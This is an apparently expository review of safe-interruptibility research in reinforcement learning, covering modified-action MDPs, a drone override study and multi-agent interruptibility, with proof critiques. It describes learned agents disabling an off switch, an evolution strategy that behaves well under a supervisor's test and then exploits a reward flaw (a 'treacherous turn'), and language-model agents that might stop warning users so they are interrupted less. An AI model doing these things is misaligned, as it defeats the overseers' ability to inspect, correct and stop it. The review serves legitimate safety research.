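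*Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model as a causal diagram in which the agent's decision affects the next state only through a separate variable for the executed action. The new diagram makes clear that the agent observes the state but not the modification when it decides.

Orseau and Armstrong had worked out how often a button must fail for exploration to remain infinite. Langlois and Everitt point out that no general rule can ensure this in their broader setting, where P_A could be anything, so they assume that the agent visits every state and action infinitely often. They therefore extend the 2016 result on what an agent learns from its data, but not the result on how it gets enough data.

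They also distinguish two ways an agent might get around a modification. An agent with an adversarial state incentive can steer towards states where the modification matters less, for instance by hiding from its supervisor or disabling the off switch. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive can shape its policy to avoid triggering the modification, for instance by making a network look harmless to an inspector.

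### What each algorithm converges to

In an ordinary MDP, an algorithm ends up behaving optimally whether it maximizes total reward, solves the equations for the optimal Q-values, or finds a policy that is greedy with respect to its own values. Langlois and Everitt show that these three objectives can lead to different behaviour once something can modify the agent's actions.

Evolution strategies maximize total reward directly. They try many slightly different policies, score each by the reward it collects, and move towards those that did best. This search treats the modifications as part of the environment, so it looks for the best policy given those modifications.

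Q-learning's target solves the equations for the optimal Q-values, and P_A doesn't appear in those equations. The proof takes one line, and Langlois and Everitt count the result among their more significant ones. It extends what Orseau and Armstrong showed for interruptions to every kind of modification, including those that depend on the policy.

Sarsa has two possible generalizations. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action in its update from the agent's own policy, as Safe-Sarsa does, and it too ignores modifications. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action the agent executes. It accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the present one, because it compares actions as if they were certain to be executed. An agent trained with it may therefore avoid a supervised place, but once there it doesn't try to get past the supervisor.

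| Algorithm | What it aims at | Adversarial state incentive? | Adversarial policy incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Best policy given the modifications | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learning | Best policy without modifications | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Best policy without modifications | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | A policy that is greedy for the values of the modified one, if such a policy exists | Yes | No |

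The last target doesn't always exist. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, the agent has three actions, and a supervisor substitutes the bad action 2 only if the policy is certain to choose action 3. Otherwise, action 3 is worth at least 2.8 and the next best action is worth 2, so the agent should always choose action 3. But once it does, the supervisor steps in and the value of action 3 drops to −0.8, so no policy in this example is greedy with respect to its own values.

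Langlois and Everitt derive the convergence of all three table-based algorithms from one theorem, an extension of a 2000 theorem by Singh and colleagues. The extension allows the next action in the update to come from any function of the current Q-table. The argument works for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, where this function picks the highest-valued action in the limit, but not for every function, because one step assumes that the function selects the same actions for the estimated table as for the correct one. The theorem's claim that there is only one solution is also too strong.

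Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 0.45 and stop, or continue to a second state where it can earn 1, which is worth 0.9 after discounting. A supervisor examines the agent's policy and, if the policy is to stop, makes sure that the agent would earn nothing in the second state. Continuing is therefore worth 0.9 if the policy is to continue and nothing if the policy is to stop, so each policy is the better choice once the agent has adopted it. Both are solutions, and Empirical Sarsa could settle on either. The problem doesn't arise with ordinary interruptions, because the operator's instructions don't depend on the agent's policy.

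Langlois and Everitt write that the division between on-policy and off-policy methods "is not predictive" of how agents adapt to modifications. Part of their evidence is Virtual Sarsa, which they classify as on-policy because it draws its next action from the agent's current policy. Yet Virtual Sarsa learns the value of a policy other than the one being executed, which is the usual definition of off-policy learning. If we call it off-policy, the division still correctly predicts which of the four algorithms ignore interruptions, but it doesn't explain why evolution strategies will shape a policy to fool a supervisor while Empirical Sarsa will not.

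### Four agents and a supervisor

To show this difference, Langlois and Everitt built a small task with a flaw in its rewards. The agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or for real, and 10 per cent of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. Completing the work properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort and lose 3 points.

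The table shows what the agents learned. The average rewards follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Chooses to work | In the simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | For real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | In the simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | For real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
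| An honest policy, for comparison | For real | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all of its 100 runs. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the test and exploit the flaw afterwards, although it needed orders of magnitude more data. Langlois and Everitt describe this as a kind of "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for an agent that cooperates until it can safely stop. Q-learning never learned to hide anything, and the supervisor caught it repeatedly. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable despite its terrible score, because it makes the flaw in the rewards obvious.

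They also ran all four algorithms on modified versions of the gridworlds. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The off-switch experiment needed a fixed learning rate, because with the shrinking rates that the theorem requires, the agents were extremely slow to learn how much reward they lose from a permanent interruption. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa then fluctuated between strategies, so the behaviour that the theory predicts in the limit was not always stable in practice, even for a tabular agent on a tiny grid.

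An engineer can still get the desired behaviour in both grids by choosing which action the agent learns from. If the agent learns from the action it executed, Q-learning ignores the modification as external to the task, which is right for the off switch. Learning from the intended action instead makes the modification part of the environment, so Q-learning takes it into account, as it should for the whisky. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only when the modification depends only on the policy's choice in the current state. The engineer must also know beforehand which disturbances the agent should plan around.

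### Policy search

Orseau and Armstrong asked whether policy-search methods could be made safely interruptible as easily as Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt's result is discouraging for methods that use only the total reward. These methods search for the best policy given the interruptions, and Orseau and Armstrong had already shown that this policy is not safely interruptible in general. Safe-Sarsa replaces a term in Sarsa's update, but a search that compares total rewards has no such term to replace. A repair may still exist, but it would have to work differently.

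Policy-gradient methods are a more important case because direct reward maximization is relatively rare in reinforcement learning. The simplest is REINFORCE, which makes each action more or less likely according to the reward that followed it. Langlois and Everitt tested it only in an appendix, on a one-step task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The modification made the agent most likely to execute the actions that its policy made least likely.

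Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa kept choosing the best action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy averaged 0.55 by learning to favour the worst action, because favouring that action made it occur rarely. REINFORCE divided its probability almost evenly between the best action and the middle one and averaged −0.54, the lowest score. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

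Ordinary interruptions are easier to analyse. Whether the operator takes over in a given state, and what he then does, doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. An overridden step therefore adds nothing of its own to the gradient, and the gradient of the reward that the agent actually collects is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ \text{not overridden}} G_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

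Here G_t is the reward from step t onwards, discounted to the start of the episode. It includes whatever the agent earns, or fails to earn, while the operator is in control.

So an agent that follows this gradient moves towards higher reward under continuing interruptions. In the two-state example from 2016, if the button works half the time, the gradient always favours action b in s₁, which keeps the agent away from the operator. Leaving the overridden steps out of the sum doesn't prevent this, because the lost reward still lowers the credit for the steps that led to them. A2C learned to press the button in the corridor for the same reason.

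Leike and colleagues say that a simple modification can sometimes make on-policy algorithms, including policy gradients, safely interruptible, but they don't describe one for policy gradients. A natural candidate is to train a critic with Safe-Sarsa's update and judge each action by the critic's estimate instead of the reward that followed. The critic would then estimate the value of the uninterrupted policy. This should work if the critic is a table and the agent explores enough, but the agent would depend entirely on its critic's accuracy, which is harder to guarantee with a neural network.

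Another option is to learn only from episodes without interruptions and give more weight to those in which an interruption was likely. This corrects the bias that comes from deleting interrupted episodes, but it can require enormous amounts of data. If a route passes through three states where the operator always presses a button that works 90 per cent of the time, only one attempt in a thousand gets through, and that attempt needs a weight of a thousand.

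Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, proposed changing the agent's experience instead of its algorithm. When someone interrupts the robot, the software switches it to a simulation, where it continues to receive reward as though it were still at work. In principle this works with any learning method, including one that learns only from total reward, because an interruption no longer reduces the total. But the simulation has to be accurate, because if it gives more reward than the real task would have, the robot has an incentive to get itself interrupted.

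### Handing control back to a drone

The most recent work to use both formalisms comes from aerospace engineers. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) take the interruption scheme from Orseau and Armstrong and the modified-action MDP from Langlois and Everitt. They extend the model to agents that see only part of the situation, and add a function that determines when the operator returns control. They also set θ to 1, so interruptions always take effect.

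They ask what happens after an interruption. A drone has to reach its destination while avoiding other aircraft, and its information about them is late, noisy and sometimes missing. It therefore relies on a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. While a pilot or a safety system is steering, this memory keeps updating on the results of manoeuvres that the drone's policy didn't choose. When the policy regains control, its memory may not accurately reflect the current situation.

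The baseline is a standard recurrent network that Conrad and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained it with the same kinds of random interruption as the three new designs. The new designs also receive a signal that someone overrode the last action, and the action the policy had proposed. One design feeds this information into the same memory as its other inputs, another gives it a separate memory, and the third uses it to adjust the drone's other inputs before they reach the memory.

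During training, the actor gets no direct credit or blame for overridden steps, while the critic still learns from the whole flight. This is essentially the gradient in the formula above. It doesn't make the drone safely interruptible in the 2016 sense, because an interruption that reduces reward can still discourage the actions before it. But the training interruptions began at random times, whatever the drone was doing, so it had little chance to learn to avoid them. The experiments don't test whether it did.

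Conrad and colleagues measured the effect of an interruption by flying each simulated mission twice from the same starting conditions, once with an interruption and once without. They left out pairs in which either drone crashed during the interruption or within 15 steps of its end, to avoid blaming the policy for a pilot's mistakes. They then counted how often only the interrupted drone crashed or failed its mission.

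| Outcome that occurred only in the interrupted flight | Baseline | New designs |
|---|---|---|
| Collision after control returned | 15% of pairs | 4–6% |
| Failed mission | 23% of pairs | 7–14% |

At best, the new designs reduced collisions by 74 per cent and failed missions by 69 per cent, without doing worse in uninterrupted flights.

In another experiment, Conrad and colleagues isolated the role of memory by copying an interrupted drone's memory into its uninterrupted twin, leaving the twin's position unchanged. Collisions rose by 4.6 per cent. Wiping the memory when control returned made matters worse, since it also discarded useful information. Long interruptions did the most damage. In about 48 per cent of pairs with a single 20-step interruption, the interrupted drone failed where its uninterrupted twin succeeded, compared with about 30 per cent of pairs with four 5-step interruptions.

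The gains were less consistent when the interruptions responded to danger. When a supervisor always took over if another aircraft came too close, the design with a separate memory did little better than the baseline. In a small trial with one human operator and 40 flights per design, the share of lost missions fell from about 65 per cent to between 21 and 25 per cent. All the experiments used simplified simulations, mostly in two dimensions. Conrad and colleagues say that more training seeds would make the results more robust. The standard baseline didn't receive the override signal, so some of the improvement may come from that extra information rather than from the arrangement of the memory.

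### Language-model agents

The policy-gradient argument applies equally to a language model that learns to carry out tasks on a computer. Suppose its developers reward it for finished tasks, and a user sometimes stops it halfway. If a stopped task earns nothing, the update makes the steps that led to the stop less likely. One of those steps may have been a message warning the user that the next command was risky. An agent that sent fewer such warnings would finish more tasks, so it could learn to leave them out without representing the user as an obstacle.

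Leaving the user's typed words out of the gradient calculation wouldn't remove this bias, just as leaving out the overridden steps doesn't remove it for a robot. And if users mostly stop dangerous tasks, dropping the stopped tasks from the training data would leave too few dangerous ones, just as deleting the warehouse robot's interrupted trips would leave too little rain in its data.

Researchers have also used the off-switch grid to test agents that work from text. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gives these agents a written description of the grid and its rules that never mentions safety, so they have to learn what is safe from experience. It adds more realistic scenarios that pose the same kinds of safety problem as its grids, including a database migration and a software deployment. In the off-switch grid, the safe policy takes the direct route and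 accepts the risk of interruption. The grid tests how an agent behaves near an off switch, whereas the 2016 definition concerns how repeated interruptions affect its learning.

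## Dynamic safe interruptibility: several agents learning at once

The 2016 theorem and the later work on modified actions both concern one agent learning alone. In many applications several agents learn side by side, and each must cope with the others' changing behaviour. El Mhamdi and colleagues, a group led from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, took up this case within a year of the original paper. They presented their results in December 2017 at NIPS, one of the largest general machine-learning conferences. Their paper contains a new definition and proofs about which kinds of learner meet it, but no experiments.

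### Two cars on a narrow road

El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars that keep learning as they drive. Adam's car is in front, Bob's is behind, and the road is too narrow for Bob to pass. Each car earns reward for getting to its destination quickly and loses some if it is too close to the car ahead. If no one interrupts them, both cars learn to drive fast with a large gap between them.

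Adam sometimes takes the controls and brakes, but not when Bob's car is right behind him, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob never touches his controls.

Since braking slows both cars, Bob's car can do better by tailgating. Suppose that a fast step earns a reward of 1, a step on which Adam brakes earns nothing, and tailgating reduces the reward by 0.2. If Adam brakes half the time when Bob's car keeps its distance and never when it tailgates, Bob's car averages 0.5 by keeping its distance and 0.8 by tailgating. It therefore learns to tailgate, and Adam stops braking. Without Adam's interventions, Bob's car would earn 1 by keeping its distance.

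Adam's controls still work, but he no longer dares to use them. If it snows, he can't safely slow down, even though the controls are meant for unforeseen situations like this.

El Mhamdi and colleagues also consider a malicious Adam, who brakes to teach Bob's car to drive dangerously. They want the cars to withstand him too, and borrow the term "Byzantine" from distributed computing for an operator who may behave arbitrarily badly.

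### Why a safe algorithm in each car isn't enough

Suppose both cars run Q-learning, which is safely interruptible when it learns alone. This doesn't help Bob's car, because nobody interrupts it, so its algorithm has no interruptions to ignore. For Bob's car, Adam's braking is part of the environment, where the car in front often slows down when there is a large gap. Q-learning treats the slowing as a consequence of keeping its distance, just as it treats being carried indoors as a consequence of going outside.

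The 2016 argument works because an interruption changes the agent's policy but not its environment. With two agents, Adam and Bob, each is part of the other's environment, so an interruption that changes only Adam's policy still changes Bob's environment.

The 2016 definition also lacks a fixed standard of comparison when several agents learn at once. It compares an agent with the best policy for the task, but one agent's best policy depends on what the others do. Driving on the left, for example, is best only if everyone else does it. The best policy therefore keeps changing while the other agents are still learning.

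El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, even in simple games. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. A definition that instead required agents to reach one would rule out such algorithms even if nobody ever interrupted them, so it couldn't isolate the harm that interruptions do.

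### The new definition

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore compare, one update at a time, how the agents learn with interruptions and how they would learn without them. Their setting is a Markov game, an MDP in which the next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, the combination of all the agents' actions. Each of the m agents has its own stop button, interruption policy and table of values, written Q⁽ⁱ⁾ for agent i.

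The system has dynamic safe interruptibility if it meets two conditions for every initiation function and every interruption policy:

1. Exploration stays infinite. Some sequence θ rises to 1 and still lets the agents try every joint action in every state infinitely often.
2. Each one-step change in the learned values is independent of θ. For every agent i and every possible new table q,

$$P\bigl(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}=q \mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,\,s_t,\,a_t,\,\theta\bigr)=P\bigl(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}=q \mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,\,s_t,\,a_t\bigr)$$

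The second condition includes all the agents' tables because they determine how the agents behave when nobody interrupts them. Bob's car may learn from how Adam's car drives by itself, but what Bob's car learns from a given step must not depend on how often Adam's brake pedal works. The action aₜ is whatever agent i's table records, either the joint action or only agent i's own.

When θ is zero, the buttons don't work. The second condition therefore means that what an agent learns from a given state and action has the same average and random variation as it would if nobody could interrupt. Any set of tables that would, on average, stay unchanged with interruptions would also stay unchanged without them, so interruptions can't create new resting points for the learning process.

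This definition doesn't require the agents to learn anything useful. A system that never changed its tables would satisfy it, provided the agents kept exploring. That system would fail Orseau and Armstrong's definition, because its behaviour never approaches the best policy.

El Mhamdi and colleagues introduce neutral learning rules to find out which algorithms meet the second condition. A rule is neutral if its update doesn't depend on θ and its data don't either, given the state, the joint action and the current values. Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't, because its data include the next action, which an operator may have chosen.

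Researchers can check neutrality by looking at what goes into the update, without a convergence proof. They can therefore apply the off-policy argument of 2016 to algorithms that nobody has shown to converge.

### Agents that see each other's actions

In the first case, every agent can see what all the others did. A joint action learner keeps a value for each combination of actions, so Bob's car has separate entries for "Adam's car drives on while I keep my distance" and "Adam's car brakes while I keep my distance". When Adam brakes, only the second entry changes, so frequent braking just makes that entry more accurate.

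El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint action learners with a neutral rule have dynamic safe interruptibility, as long as exploration shrinks slowly enough. The proof is short. Write F for the update rule, a for the joint action and Q for all the current tables. The probability that the update produces the value q is

$$\sum_{r,\,s'} P\bigl(F(s,a,r,s',Q)=q\bigr)\;P(r,s'\mid s,a)$$

The first factor is independent of θ because the rule is neutral, and the second is independent of θ because the environment responds to the joint action in the same way no matter who chose it. So the sum doesn't depend on θ, as the second condition requires.

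The agents must see the actions that were executed. If Bob's car recorded what Adam's software had intended, it would sometimes record "drives on" with a slow step, and the entry for driving on would be wrong. Deep Q-learning needed the same precaution in the off-switch grid.

Joint tables also take much more memory. With ten agents that each have five actions, every agent's joint table needs 9,765,625 entries per state, whereas a table of only its own actions needs five.

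A correct table doesn't determine what the agent should do, either. Bob's car has a value in its table for keeping its distance if Adam's car drives on, but the table doesn't show whether Adam's car will. If the agents share a goal and there is only one best joint action, each can play its part. Otherwise they need some other way to choose. They could predict each other's actions from past behaviour, but this brings the problem back. A car that counts how often Adam brakes will expect 0.5 from keeping its distance and 0.8 from tailgating, so it will tailgate even though every entry in its table is right.

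El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that for such agents the definition should cover every quantity the policy depends on, not only the Q-values. For agents whose interests conflict, they suggest minimax, which picks the action with the best worst case. It doesn't need to predict what the other agents will do, so it avoids relying on predictions distorted by past interruptions.

### A coordination game

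Agents often can't see each other's actions, or there are too many agents to store a value for every combination of their actions. Each agent then becomes an independent learner, which keeps values for its own actions and treats the others' actions as randomness in the environment.

A small game shows how this fails. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The game has one state and a discount factor of zero, so only the immediate reward counts. Both agents use Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration. The operators press both agents' buttons at every step. When A's button works, A plays 0, and when B's button works, B plays 1.

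Suppose that B currently rates action 1 higher, and A plays 0. A receives a reward only if B also plays 0. For that to happen, B's button has to fail, which has probability 1 − θ. B then has to make a random move, with probability ε, and the move has to be 0, with probability ½. Altogether the chance is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-\theta)$$

With ε = 0.1, this is 0.05 if the button never works and 0.005 if it works nine times in ten. The distribution of A's next value therefore depends on θ, which violates the second condition. Q-learning is neutral, so this also shows that neutrality isn't enough for independent learners. A neutral rule guarantees that the data are independent of θ given the joint action, but A observes only its own action.

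The proof by El Mhamdi and colleagues ends with this single update. In the case they chose, the interruptions don't change A's preference, because action 1 is better for A at either value of θ. The damage is easier to see if B may prefer either action. The chance that A's action 0 earns a reward, with ε = 0.1, is as follows:

| How often the button works | B prefers 0 | B prefers 1 |
|---|---|---|
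| Never | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.095 | 0.005 |

Action 1 gets the remaining probability. Without interruptions, A should copy B. With interruptions, A does better by playing 1 whatever B prefers, because the operator makes B play 1 at least 90 per cent of the time. Likewise, B learns to prefer 0 because that matches what the operator makes A do.

If the operators now leave, A plays 1 and B plays 0, because each agent has learned the best response to the other's operator. They earn nothing, apart from the occasional lucky random move, until they relearn. Two uninterrupted agents wouldn't settle on these actions, since either could gain by switching.

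Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier studied independent learners in games like this one in 1998. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the 1998 results as showing that the agents end up playing an equilibrium, though their Q-values needn't converge. Independent learners lose this property when they are interrupted.

### Deleting interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose to fix this by telling the agents about interruptions. At the end of each step, before updating its table, every agent receives a signal showing whether an operator overrode any of them. If so, all the agents discard that step.

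In the coordination game, the filter keeps only the steps on which both buttons failed. On those steps B chose its own action, so A's action 0 earns a reward with probability 0.95 or 0.05, depending on B's preference, as in the first row of the table. Independent learners that use a neutral rule and this filter have dynamic safe interruptibility.

This seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong, who had warned that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. They cited an online post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, which gives the example of an agent choosing between two actions worth ½ and ⅓ before discounting. The worse action leads to state s₁, and from there the agent moves at random to either s₃ or s₄. People interrupt the agent whenever it reaches s₃, then delete the whole episode. Every remaining episode that passes through s₁ continues to s₄, so the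 worse action appears to be worth ⅔. The agent now chooses that action and ends up in s₃ more often than before.

El Mhamdi and colleagues cite the same example, but their procedure deletes less. The post's method discards the entire episode, including the random step from s₁ to s₃. Their filter would discard only what the agent did in s₃ while the operator was in control. The step from s₁ to s₃ would stay in the record, so the estimate would stay at ⅓.

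Deleting single steps is safe only under a further assumption. Whether anyone interrupts a step must not depend on how that step turns out. Let Θ be 1 if an operator overrode any agent on the step and 0 otherwise. El Mhamdi and colleagues write the requirement as

$$P(\Theta\mid s,a,r,s')=P(\Theta\mid s,a)$$

Given the state and the joint action, whether a step is interrupted must be independent of the reward and the next state. The paper's appendix describes a case that violates this condition. If people mark a step as interrupted whenever it ends in one particular state, deleting the interrupted steps removes every record of reaching that state, and the agent concludes that the state is unreachable.

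The formal model satisfies this requirement because each agent reads its button before it acts, and the environment then responds only to the joint action. This order of events also keeps the record of the other agents' choices unbiased. Suppose B's operator could see B's next action and pressed the button only when it was 0. If B would play 0 on 95 per cent of steps and the button works nine times in ten, B plays 0 on only about 66 per cent of the steps left after deletion. A would then underestimate how often B plays 0, by an amount that depends on θ, even though the equation above still holds.

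Real operators could easily break the assumption. If Adam brakes because he sees ice that neither car's sensors detect, his interruptions predict skidding, and deleting those steps leaves Bob's car with too few examples of ice in its data. The filter is therefore safe if people interrupt at random or react to things the agents can also observe, but not if they act on knowledge the agents lack, which is a common reason for having a human operator.

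The filter also discards much of the data. If operators press every button at every step and each press works nine times in ten, two agents can learn from only one step in 100, and five agents from one in 100,000. The share of usable steps approaches zero as θ approaches 1.

An off-policy agent can avoid some of this loss. Interruptions to its own actions cause it no trouble, so it only needs to discard the steps on which someone interrupted another agent. In the two-agent case, it could then keep 10 per cent of its steps. The signal would have to show whether any of the other agents had been interrupted, not just whether there had been an interruption.

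El Mhamdi and colleagues consider the interruption signal realistic because agents already receive rewards and states from the environment and could receive the signal in the same way. On a real road, though, Adam's car would have to transmit the fact that a person had braked, in a form Bob's car could understand. In their conclusion, they concede that safe interruptibility may be impossible for agents that don't communicate at all, and that the cars would need some global norms of communication. They also recommend dynamic safe interruptibility as the right notion for systems that don't communicate. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless the interruption signal doesn't count as communication.

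### Which equilibrium the agents reach

The overall course of learning may depend on θ even if every update is independent of it. The second condition covers what an agent learns from a given state and action, but interruptions also affect which states and actions occur. El Mhamdi and colleagues concede that some entries may therefore get more updates than others, and that this can bias the agents towards one equilibrium when several exist.

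The coordination game has two good outcomes, both agents playing 0 and both playing 1. Suppose joint action learners start with tables full of zeros and a learning rate of 0.1, and operators force each agent to play 0 nine times in ten. Over the first hundred steps, the agents on average play 0 together at least 81 times and 1 together at most once. The learned value of playing 0 together is then almost exactly 1, while that of playing 1 together is around 0.1 or still zero. The agents will coordinate on 0 because the operators forced them to play it so often.

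The bias is harmless in this game because both outcomes give the same reward. If playing 1 together gave a reward of 2, joint action learners would eventually discover this, because they never stop exploring. In more complicated games, exploration may not get agents out of a poor equilibrium. This weakens the claim that safe interruptibility makes agents resilient to Byzantine operators, since a malicious Adam may be able to choose which of the uninterrupted cars' equilibria they reach, even though he can't create a new one.

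Deleting the interrupted steps removes this bias in a game with only one state, because the remaining steps are ordinary uninterrupted play. It doesn't remove the bias in a game with more than one state, because the operators still influence which states the agents visit, and the agents learn from what they do there after the operators stop interrupting.

Uneven updates would probably be more of a problem with neural networks than with tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues think a network might overfit the states that interruptions push the agents into. They suggest adjusting experience replay, in which an agent learns from samples of its stored past steps, so that it more often samples steps from periods when nobody had interrupted for a long time, but they left this for later work. They also argue that their definition suits neural networks better than the 2016 definition, because it doesn't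 depend on a proof that the agent reaches the optimum.

### How often the buttons have to fail

The condition on exploration becomes harder to meet as the number of agents grows. In the worst case, the operators press every button at every step, and there is some joint action in which no agent would be following either its operator or its own current preference. The agents try this joint action only if all m buttons fail and all m agents happen to make the right random move. On each visit to the state, the probability is

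$$\frac{\bigl[\varepsilon\,(1-\theta)\bigr]^m}{|A|}$$

where |A| is the number of joint actions. These probabilities must add up to infinity over the visits, as they must for one agent.

El Mhamdi and colleagues give two schedules that are supposed to achieve this. One of them doesn't work as printed. It sets

$$\varepsilon=\frac{c}{\sqrt[m]{n}},\qquad \theta=1-\frac{c'}{\sqrt[m]{n}}$$

where n counts the visits to the state. Raising ε to the power m gives something proportional to 1/n, and so does raising 1 − θ to the power m. Their product is proportional to 1/n², but the proof in the extended version has 1/n. The difference is decisive, because the terms 1/n² add up to less than 1.65, not to infinity. With two agents, two actions each and both constants at 1, the expected number of times that the agents try the neglected joint action is about 0.4, over an infinite number of visits.

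The schedule is also too fast for a single agent. With m = 1, it should reduce to something like Orseau and Armstrong's, in which ε and the button's failure rate each shrink as 1/√n. Instead, each shrinks as 1/n.

Replacing the m-th roots with 2m-th roots fixes the schedule, which then matches the 2016 version when there is only one agent. The table shows how often a press fails after 10,000 visits to a state, with c′ = 1.

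| Agents | As printed | With 2m-th roots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 16% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |

The mistake doesn't undermine the other theorems, because they need only one schedule that works. The second schedule, the logarithmic one from 2016, works for any number of agents. The results also hold for independent learners that delete interrupted steps, since the formula above counts only steps on which every button failed.

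With the repaired roots, though, each button becomes less reliable as the number of agents grows. In a group of ten, an operator's button would fail more often than it works after 10,000 visits. The logarithmic schedule keeps the buttons equally reliable for any number of agents, but the agents explore much less. After a million steps, with both constants at 1 and two actions per agent, two agents try the neglected joint action about once in 146,000 visits to the state, and five agents try it about once in eight trillion.

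## What reviewers objected to and what multi-agent researchers did next

NIPS published three anonymous reviews alongside the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues. They show how reviewers at a general machine-learning conference judged interruptibility, though only for a paper that the conference accepted. None of them doubted that the problem belonged at the conference. Reviewer 3 called it important and thought the machine-learning community would value the work, but said they weren't an expert in the area. Reviewer 2 found it "an interesting theoretical extension of RL" and had the most objections. Reviewer 1 examined the proofs most closely and wasn't fully confident in them.

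### How the two definitions are related

Reviewer 1 asked whether dynamic safe interruptibility implies the 2016 property, or the other way round. The main text of the final paper does not include an answer.

For a single agent, neither the 2016 definition nor the 2017 one implies the other. An agent that keeps exploring but never changes its table meets the 2017 definition and fails the 2016 one. An agent that uses Sarsa's update for its first thousand steps and Q-learning's from then on can do the reverse. It can satisfy the 2016 definition, which only concerns the limit, because Q-learning can reach the right table from any starting point. But its early updates depend on how often the button works, so it fails the 2017 definition, which covers every update.

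Reviewer 1 also wondered whether independent learners might have the new property without the old one. That question has no general answer, because the 2016 definition has no fixed standard of comparison when several agents learn at once.

### A disputed step in a proof

Reviewer 1's other main comment concerned the lemma behind the deletion of interrupted steps. According to this lemma, the steps that remain give an independent learner data that don't depend on θ. Write u for the agent's own action, a for the joint action, and Θ = 0 for a step on which no operator overrode anyone. Leaving out the state and the Q-values, which appear in every term, the proof uses

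$$P(a,\Theta=0\mid u)=P(\Theta=0\mid u)\;P(a\mid u,\Theta=0)$$

The reviewer thought that the first factor on the right should also depend on a, in which case it couldn't be moved outside a sum over joint actions. But the equation is correct as printed, because it is the chain rule of probability. The last factor already accounts for any connection between the other agents' actions and the interruptions.

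A later line in the same proof deserved more attention because it equates, without justification, the steps left after deletion with steps taken when no button works. The claim does hold in the paper's model, because each agent reads its button before it acts.

None of the reviewers mentioned the faulty exploration schedule, under which the buttons become reliable too quickly for the agents to keep exploring. Reviewer 2 credited the paper with showing that such schedules are robust to interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues left the schedule unchanged in the final version.

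### Tables, networks and replay

Reviewer 2 rightly objected that the analysis covers only lookup tables, although most applications need function approximators such as neural networks. The reviewer also asked what the biggest obstacle to extending the analysis was. The final paper added that a convergence proof isn't needed, but this doesn't identify the obstacle.

The main difficulty is probably that a network uses the same weights for many states. Suppose two states have correct values of 10 and 0, and the network is so small that it must give both the same estimate. The estimate will settle at the average of the two values, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. If it visits them equally often, the estimate is 5. If an operator's interruptions keep steering it towards the better state, so that it spends 90 per cent of its time there, the estimate is 9. The system can still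 meet the 2017 definition, because no single update depends on θ once the weights, state and action are given. But the interruptions have changed the value at which the estimate settles, which the definition prevents when the agent uses a table instead of a network.

Experience replay creates another problem, because past interruptions affect which steps the agent has stored. Two agents with identical weights that take the same action in the same state could make different updates because their buttons had worked at different rates. Ordinary replay therefore violates the 2017 definition as written, even when the agent keeps its values in a table. Researchers could repair the definition by also taking the stored steps as given.

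In their preprint, El Mhamdi and colleagues had suggested a replay scheme that favours steps from long after the last interruption. Whether this is practical depends on how often people interrupt. If they interrupt at random on 1 per cent of steps, about 60 per cent of steps follow at least 50 uninterrupted ones, but if they interrupt on 10 per cent, the share falls to about 0.5 per cent. The scheme would therefore have almost no such steps to favour when operators interrupt at every opportunity, which is the case the theorems are designed for.

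### On-policy methods and missing experiments

Reviewer 2 called the lack of results for on-policy methods a major omission, but acknowledged that they might be outside the paper's scope. Safe-Sarsa's update meets the definition, so the omission is less serious for Sarsa than for policy-gradient methods, many of which have no Q-values for the definition to apply to.

The reviewer suggested strong entropy regularization, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. This would help the agent explore, but the operator's actions would still affect its estimates. The final paper instead recommends off-policy methods for single-agent systems.

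Reviewer 2 also asked whether agents could benefit from learning a model of the interruptions, and they could. In the coordination game, if B prefers 0 but its operator makes it play 1 nine times in ten, A's action 0 earns a reward on 9.5 per cent of steps. An agent with a model of what B's operator does, and how often, could divide this by the 10 per cent of steps on which B's button fails and recover the uninterrupted figure of 95 per cent, without an interruption signal or deleting anything.

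Each reward would then count ten times as much, which would make the estimates noisier. The method also doesn't meet the 2017 definition, because the amount of noise depends on θ even though the average doesn't. So the definition excludes some methods that would remove the bias.

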